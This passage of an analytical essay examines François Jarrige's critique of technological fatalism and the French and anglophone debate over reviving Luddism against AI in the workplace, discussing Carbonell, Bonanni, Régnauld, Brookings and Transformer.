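He returned to the subject in the spring of 2017 with "Promesses robotiques et liquidation du politique" ("Robotic promises and the liquidation of politics"), an article in the journal Esprit. It appeared during a French presidential campaign in which a tax on robots was debated. According to Rolland-Villemot's review of the whole issue, *Le problème technique* (2018), Jarrige argues that the desire for robots makes up for a lack of political thought. He connects this desire with "technological solutionism",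 the belief that technology can solve social problems, and says that a general obsession with innovation is helping to do away with politics. He complains that people now expect machines to take the place of political reform, whereas in 1848 socialists told workers that political reform would make machinery a blessing.

The idea of a robot tax was old, though probably few people in the campaign knew that. In 2021 Jarrige published an article about three petitions on taxing machines that British workers sent to Parliament between 1830 and 1833. These were even earlier than the French petitions he had studied.

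In those years he also wrote against digital teaching in schools and universities, and against "smart cities". In September 2020, President Emmanuel Macron compared opponents of 5G mobile networks to the Amish. Jarrige replied within days in the online daily AOC that Macron had fallen into the trap of "technosolutionism".

His first contribution to a book about AI seems to have been "A genealogy of technocritics", a chapter in a volume edited by the Montreal law professor Karim Benyekhlef. The book grew out of two academic events on criticism of technology and the legal implications of AI. Benyekhlef (2021), in *AI and Law*, connects these themes by arguing that the status and "magical power" that societies give to technology also affect the law and how people understand it. Jarrige has a similar interest in how machines acquired their prestige.

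### The 2025 essay on AI and work

Jarrige wrote about AI at greater length on 6 November 2025 in *Le travail au temps de l'IA* ("Work in the age of AI"), a review of a book by the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell. Carbonell argues that AI degrades jobs more than it abolishes them. Jarrige largely agrees and adds several points of his own.

His main target is technological fatalism, the belief that a technology will spread whatever people decide and that they can only adapt. He sees it taking hold in large companies, schools and public administration, where he says nobody may object or express doubt. He blames economists of innovation such as Philippe Aghion, who had just won the Nobel prize and who, he says, wants to remove every brake on AI. He also blames the "usual prophets" of digital technology, who warn against falling behind in global competition. He thinks such people ignore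 the environmental and political questions that AI raises. He had made a related argument in *Technocritiques*. According to Mabi, he says there that techno-optimists invented the talk of "adapting" to make their critics look reactionary.

Jarrige overstates the silence, since later in the same essay he cites people who are objecting in public. He also conflates two arguments, because somebody may believe that France is free to reject AI and still think it would lose out to countries that accept it. The petitioners of 1848 who asked for limits across Europe had seen this difficulty. Jarrige treats the worry about competitiveness as part of an old mythology of progress, and does not say what a country that holds back should do about rivals that go ahead.

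He also writes that AI, strictly speaking, does not exist, because the term covers several competing technical approaches. In symbolic AI, programmers give the computer explicit rules and facts to reason with, while in connectionist AI, networks of simple units learn from data. For today's systems, he accepts a French education ministry definition, which covers digital services that use probabilistic algorithms, trained on vast amounts of data, to produce results comparable to those of human thought.

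This doubt could have supported his claim that refusing one technique does not mean refusing them all. A translator, for example, might refuse to spend the day correcting a machine's drafts and have no opinion about the software that cancer specialists use. But Jarrige does not develop the idea. He writes about "AI" in the singular for the rest of the essay, so he is open to the objection that Contretemps made to his use of "technique".

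Carbonell ends his book with a call for a Luddite revival, which prompts Jarrige to trace the history of the word. "Luddism" had long been an insult, but for the past forty years it has come back with each new controversy, held up as a threat by people who promote technological revolutions or as a model by people who oppose them. In the 1990s Kirkpatrick Sale called for a "neo-Luddite" movement against computerisation. In the early 2000s the group Pièces et main d'œuvre held Luddite cafés in Grenoble to oppose the growth of the city's high-tech industry. In 2011 the historian David Edgerton published "In praise of Luddism" in Nature, asking scientists to give up useless research and reject the "technological imperative".

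Jarrige clearly sides with the people who use the word with approval. He dismisses the sociologist Franck Cochoy's recent case against Luddism as strange and abstract. In 2023 he wrote the entry on Luddism for a book supporting Les Soulèvements de la Terre, an environmental movement that the French government was trying to dissolve.

The essay is about work and who controls it. Jarrige does not discuss whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems or whether such systems could cause a catastrophe, though he knows the older literature on technology that ends the world. In 2008 he and the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz edited extracts from Eugène Huzar's 1855 book *La fin du monde par la science* ("The end of the world through science"), and *Technocritiques* covers later fiction on the theme.

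Jarrige gives only two current examples of how people might organise resistance. Before the 2026 municipal elections, French associations were calling for less digital technology and a refusal of AI. A group of Dutch academics had also published an open letter against the uncritical adoption of AI in universities. Neither example involves breaking anything or comes from the factories and offices that Carbonell's argument is mostly about.

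Jarrige regrets that Carbonell did not look more closely at resistance in the daily life of offices, factories and schools, or within the unions. He also wanted to know more about the people who promote AI inside organisations. Much of his own work on the nineteenth century was research of this kind, but he has no comparable evidence about AI, and he says that the inquiry must continue.

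## How are the Luddites invoked in the argument over AI, and what is said against it?

Kirkpatrick Sale, the Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre (PMO) and David Edgerton all revived the Luddites before the present argument over AI, but none of them started from the situation of workers whose employer was bringing in a machine. Alonso (2022), in *Luddismo y neo-luddismo*, finds that neo-Luddism has split into several types with very different interests, and proposes an "enlightened" type that would criticise innovation by rational argument. PMO has since turned to AI, which it treats as the latest in a series of "technological putsches". But the most developed French case for a Luddite revival is about the workplace.

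### Carbonell's case for a Luddite revival

Juan Sebastián Carbonell, who wrote his thesis on car workers at the Peugeot plant in Mulhouse, has distrusted predictions that work is about to disappear since before ChatGPT came out. In Jacobin's *No, Automation Isn't Going to Make Work Disappear* (2022), he argues that the main problem with new technology is that employers use it to worsen conditions, hold down wages and make hours more flexible.

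Carbonell's 2025 book, *Un taylorisme augmenté* ("An augmented Taylorism"), applies the argument to AI. Frederick Taylor was the American engineer who split jobs into small, timed tasks so that managers instead of workers decided how to do them. Godin (2025) explains in *L'IA, une machine à dégrader le travail* that Carbonell sees Taylorism above all as a fight against workers' know-how and thinks AI extends that fight to skilled professions.

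Carbonell's clearest example is translation. Translators used to start from the original text. Now they start from a machine's draft, which has already settled most of the choices, and correct its errors, often at a faster pace. Their experience counts for less. The job still exists and may still require a degree, but translators have lost control of the creative part. Carbonell finds much the same among journalists. He also thinks AI strengthens management by software, in which performance scores determine who gets a reward or loses their job. The employer knows more than the worker about how the scores work, and can present a demand as an objective result from the computer.

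Carbonell argues that AI spreads because the industry makes promises, the media repeat them, and money and research follow, not because it is more efficient. In his account, a technology succeeds when the people who control economic resources decide that it suits their interests. He concludes that workers can contest it, and he defends Luddism as a "means of influencing technological change at work". His position is close to Hobsbawm's idea of bargaining by riot, but it does not include rioting.

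It is less clear whether Carbonell drew on Jarrige's work. Jarrige writes in his review that Carbonell draws on historians of earlier disputes over machinery, and he cites three of his own books in a footnote. The footnote does not show that Carbonell cites those books, and Godin's review never mentions Jarrige. Carbonell and Jarrige agree about the Luddites, but the reviews give no evidence that one got the idea from the other.

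### Does AI degrade jobs or remove them?

It is hard to establish how many jobs AI will remove. In *La propriété du monde de la révolution industrielle à l'intelligence artificielle* (October 2026), the artist Chatonsky quotes an International Monetary Fund estimate that almost 40 per cent of employment worldwide, and about 60 per cent in advanced economies, is exposed to AI. He adds that exposure does not necessarily mean replacement. The term covers both a translator who now corrects drafts and one who no longer gets any work. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether Carbonell or the people who predict mass redundancy are right.

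Counting the layoffs that companies blame on AI would also be a crude test. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but the count would leave out people whom companies never hired and freelancers who stop getting commissions, and many translators are freelancers. To find out whether the remaining jobs have got worse, someone would have to study the jobs themselves, as Carbonell has done for a few professions.

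Carbonell argues that AI still needs a great deal of human labour, from the badly paid people who label its training data to the people who correct its output. But the translator he describes spends the day correcting drafts because the drafts contain mistakes. If the models keep improving, employers will need fewer correctors, and the jobs that AI has made worse may later disappear. Similarly, the pay of England's hand-loom weavers fell for decades before their trade died out.

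### Cochoy's "antiluddism" and Bonanni's reply

In June 2025 Franck Cochoy, a Toulouse sociologist who specializes in markets and marketing, published the essay "Pour l'antiluddisme" in AOC. Bonanni (2025) replied with a long open letter on the radical-left site lundi.am, *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?*. By Bonanni's account, Cochoy holds that people who deny AI the same kind of intelligence as humans are guilty of anthropocentrism, a prejudice comparable to racism or sexism. Cochoy calls such people Luddites and asks for an "open but cautious" welcome for intelligent machines. Bonanni's account is mocking and hostile, but Jarrige describes the argument in similar terms.

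If the summary is fair, Cochoy has given the word a new meaning, since the Luddites of 1811 were not arguing about whether machines could think.

Bonanni replies that "intelligence" has at least four senses: a stock of knowledge, the ability to understand, the ability to act effectively, and the ability to live well with one's surroundings and other people. Cochoy borrows the neuroscientist Anil Seth's definition, the capacity to achieve goals in many environments, which Bonanni thinks covers only effective action. He thinks measuring people by this standard lowers them without raising machines. A person who accepts being an advanced machine can become an obsolete one, as Garry Kasparov found when a computer beat him at chess. Bonanni expects AI to keep getting better at tasks he now thinks of as human, so better results alone would not refute him, but they would make it harder to say what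 understanding machines lack.

Bonanni's practical advice is weaker. He says that refusing AI is easy because, for ordinary people, it is a gadget they don't need. That may be true of a chatbot at home, but Carbonell's translators cannot boycott the software their clients require. This argument also fits badly with his own claim that AI is a weapon of capital and threatens women's jobs in particular. He also suggests obstructing new data centres and chip factories, and perhaps throwing custard pies at AI's promoters.

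Bonanni does not cite Jarrige, and his Luddism is much broader than any Jarrige found in the archives. Bonanni holds that no society can be equal unless it rejects "machines and the social relation they impose". By contrast, the rioters of Romilly in 1848 insisted that they would touch only the circular frames.

### A quarrel among the critics

Irénée Régnauld objects to some of this writing from inside the same movement. He is a doctoral student in sociology and a co-founder of the technocritical association Le Mouton numérique (Lefèvre, 2026, *La technologie n'est pas intrinsèquement fasciste*). His essay *La sommation technologique*, published by La Fabrique in September 2026, contains what he calls an internal critique of technocritique.

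He has in mind critics who, he thinks, treat a break with industrial modernity as their unspoken goal, and others who respond to AI only by calling for a halt or a moratorium, without challenging the capitalist order that finances it. He fears that nostalgia for a world before industry will undermine the emancipation these critics want and may leave them open to co-optation. He also warns them against relying on the claim that AI does not work. The French are among the heaviest users of generative AI in the world, and language models are already changing the pace of work and the balance of power in many occupations.

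Régnauld's alternative is democratic control over the design of technology. Society would cut back what it should and direct the rest to openly debated purposes. He looks to trade unions, public services, a right not to digitise, and social ownership of essential infrastructure. Guillaud (2026), in *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, welcomes the book as a way past the choice between merging with technology and burning everything.

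In October 2026 two historians disagreed in the ecological journal Terrestres. Allier and Lapière-Bourrély (2026), in *Qu'est-ce que la technocritique ?*, return to the foundations of the movement and emphasise the material side of technology. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to take over AI and run it for better ends, because a data centre uses the same electricity, water and metals whoever owns it. Régnauld, who recognises this, cites a forecast that the electricity demand of Europe's data centres will rise from about 97 terawatt-hours in 2023 to between 165 and 200 in 2030, and he wants to reduce some uses. So the dispute is probably about how much would be left to own after those reductions.

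Jarrige is connected to both sides of this exchange but has not taken part in it. Régnauld's introduction uses the word that Jarrige chose as a title in 2014, but does not cite him. Jarrige's CV (2024) lists Terrestres among the journals he serves as a committee member, but this does not mean that he shares the views in its reply to Régnauld.

### The same Luddites in English

English-speaking writers have reached a similar reading of the Luddites without Jarrige. *We should all be Luddites* (2025), an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes them as skilled workers who objected to how a few owners, backed by the state, were using machines to take control of workers' livelihoods. For this it relies on *Blood in the Machine* by the American journalist Brian Merchant, and it does not mention Jarrige. Merchant presents the Luddites as fighting "the enclosure of their future".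 An American writer could get most of this directly from Hobsbawm and Thompson, who both wrote in English.

Brookings shares Jarrige's dislike of technological fatalism, but its demands are fairly moderate. It wants rules on where employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers. It asks journalists to write "error" instead of "hallucination" when a model makes something up, and to stop treating the spread of AI as inevitable. Brookings discloses that Google and Microsoft give it money, and says that donations did not influence the essay. The word "Luddite" has lost much of its force as an insult when an institution with such donors can tell everyone to be one. In France, too, the sympathetic reading has spread well beyond the left. *Qui étaient les luddites ?* (2026), published by the right-leaning news site Atlantico, presents the Luddites as workers whom later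 generations caricatured as enemies of progress.

The new account of the Luddites is slightly oversimplified. Brookings writes that they "weren't afraid of machines", which fits the Nottinghamshire knitters but hardly the Yorkshire croppers.

### Later generations were richer, and resistance failed

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* begins with Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe who appealed to the Doge of Venice against the printing press in the 1470s and was ignored. Against the Luddites, the article argues that industrialisation eventually gave people longer lives and higher living standards, and that even at the time many more people stood to gain from cheap cloth than to lose a skilled trade. Up to a million people worked in British textiles, but active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands. The article predicts that the reaction against AI will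 be "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless", because law students may lose openings but most people will pay lower legal fees.

The article concedes that for some three decades before the 1840s, productivity and profits rose while wages did not, a period economic historians call Engels' Pause. A cropper who was forty in 1812 would have been nearly seventy by the end of it. The article also acknowledges that AI threatens professionals such as lawyers, doctors and accountants, who make up a far larger share of the population than ever before and have influence over politics and the media that the workers hit hardest by industrialisation lacked. It accepts that the gap between losing old jobs and gaining new ones may be longer this time, and perhaps unbridgeable.

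Later prosperity shows that the machines were worth having, but not that croppers and weavers should have borne the hardship they caused. Chatonsky points to proposals that Thompson found circulating among the croppers. One was to introduce the machines gradually and find other work for the men they displaced. Another was to support the unemployed with a tax of sixpence a yard on machine-dressed cloth, which seems unlikely to have kept later generations poor.

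Transformer's claim that resistance failed also depends on defining success as blocking a technology entirely and for good, which the article says hardly any group of workers has managed. But Hobsbawm and Horn both describe riots that delayed machines or won concessions, and a ten-year delay could matter a great deal to someone in mid-career. The article is a more convincing warning to people who expect to stop AI altogether than to people who want to bargain over its terms.

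One reader argued in a comment under the article that displaced textile workers could still do other jobs in the industrial economy, whereas AI may also take over the thinking that a displaced professional's next job would require. If that is right, nobody can count on a recovery like the one that followed Engels' Pause, and the history of the Luddites is a poor guide for both AI's critics and its defenders.

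### There is no loom to smash

Breaking a frame hurt the hosier who owned it. But a company that rents an AI service loses very little if somebody smashes a computer in its office, because the supplier can run the same model from another building. Chatonsky, who thinks the comparison with 1811 is useful up to a point, notes that the croppers' machines stood in particular workshops, while generative AI depends on a chain of equipment spread over many places.

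People are already campaigning against the data centres that AI runs on. Régnauld cites a count of about fifteen local campaigns in France in December 2025. He welcomes them but doubts that they are enough. Protesters can occupy the site of a giant irrigation reservoir, since it serves the area around it, but digital infrastructure is too scattered for the same tactic to work well. The data centre that protesters block may also have no connection to the harm they object to. Blocking one near Marseille, for example, would do nothing for a translator whose agency in Paris uses servers in Ireland.

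Carbonell's version of Luddism largely avoids this objection, because he wants workers to contest AI at work, where an employer can give way. Chatonsky thinks resistance needs someone who can give way. The musician Nick Cave made no demand of anyone when he called a song that ChatGPT had written in his style a grotesque mockery of being human. The croppers could at least petition Parliament, and they turned to violence after it refused them.

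Workers threatened by AI may be in a weaker position than the Luddites were in 1811. Hobsbawm pointed out that strike-breakers could not use a broken frame. If translators strike today, the translation software keeps running, and their absence costs the employer less as the software improves.

### One name for several policies

The word "Luddite" now covers regulation (Brookings), struggle in the workplace (Carbonell) and the wish to be rid of AI (Bonanni). Chatonsky separates five responses to machinery: refusing it, regulating its use, taking ownership of it, mastering the knowledge behind it, and trusting in progress. Refusal conflicts with regulation, because regulators expect companies to go on using AI under better rules, and with collective ownership, because people who want to own data centres need them to exist. *Machinisme et esclavagisme* (2024), published by Smart, a Belgian cooperative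 for freelance workers, rejects outrage at AI and calls for workers to "enslave" it collectively.

The disagreement has become bitter in France. Pièces et main d'œuvre (PMO), one of the best-known French groups to have claimed the Luddites, says that several left-wing collectives in Lille attacked it and Anti-Tech Résistance in December 2025, accusing them of bringing out a repressed fascism within ecology. PMO says that Les Soulèvements de la Terre joined in. Its account is sarcastic and partisan, but it places PMO in opposition to the movement that Jarrige wrote his entry on Luddism to defend.

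A calmer version appears in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Deux écologies irréconciliables ?* (2026), the announcement of a debate between Régnauld and the essayist Matthieu Amiech. The organisers describe two kinds of environmentalist. One wants to socialise the means of production and win state power through elections, while the other wants to reduce the place of digital technology in society and end several fields of scientific research.

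Chatonsky answers the charge of vagueness by saying that the original Luddites also combined these responses, sometimes in the same person. That is true of the croppers, but they could move from one response to another as circumstances changed. They asked for a tax and for the enforcement of the law, and took up hammers when those requests failed. People who want to run the data centres and people who want to close them cannot take turns that way.
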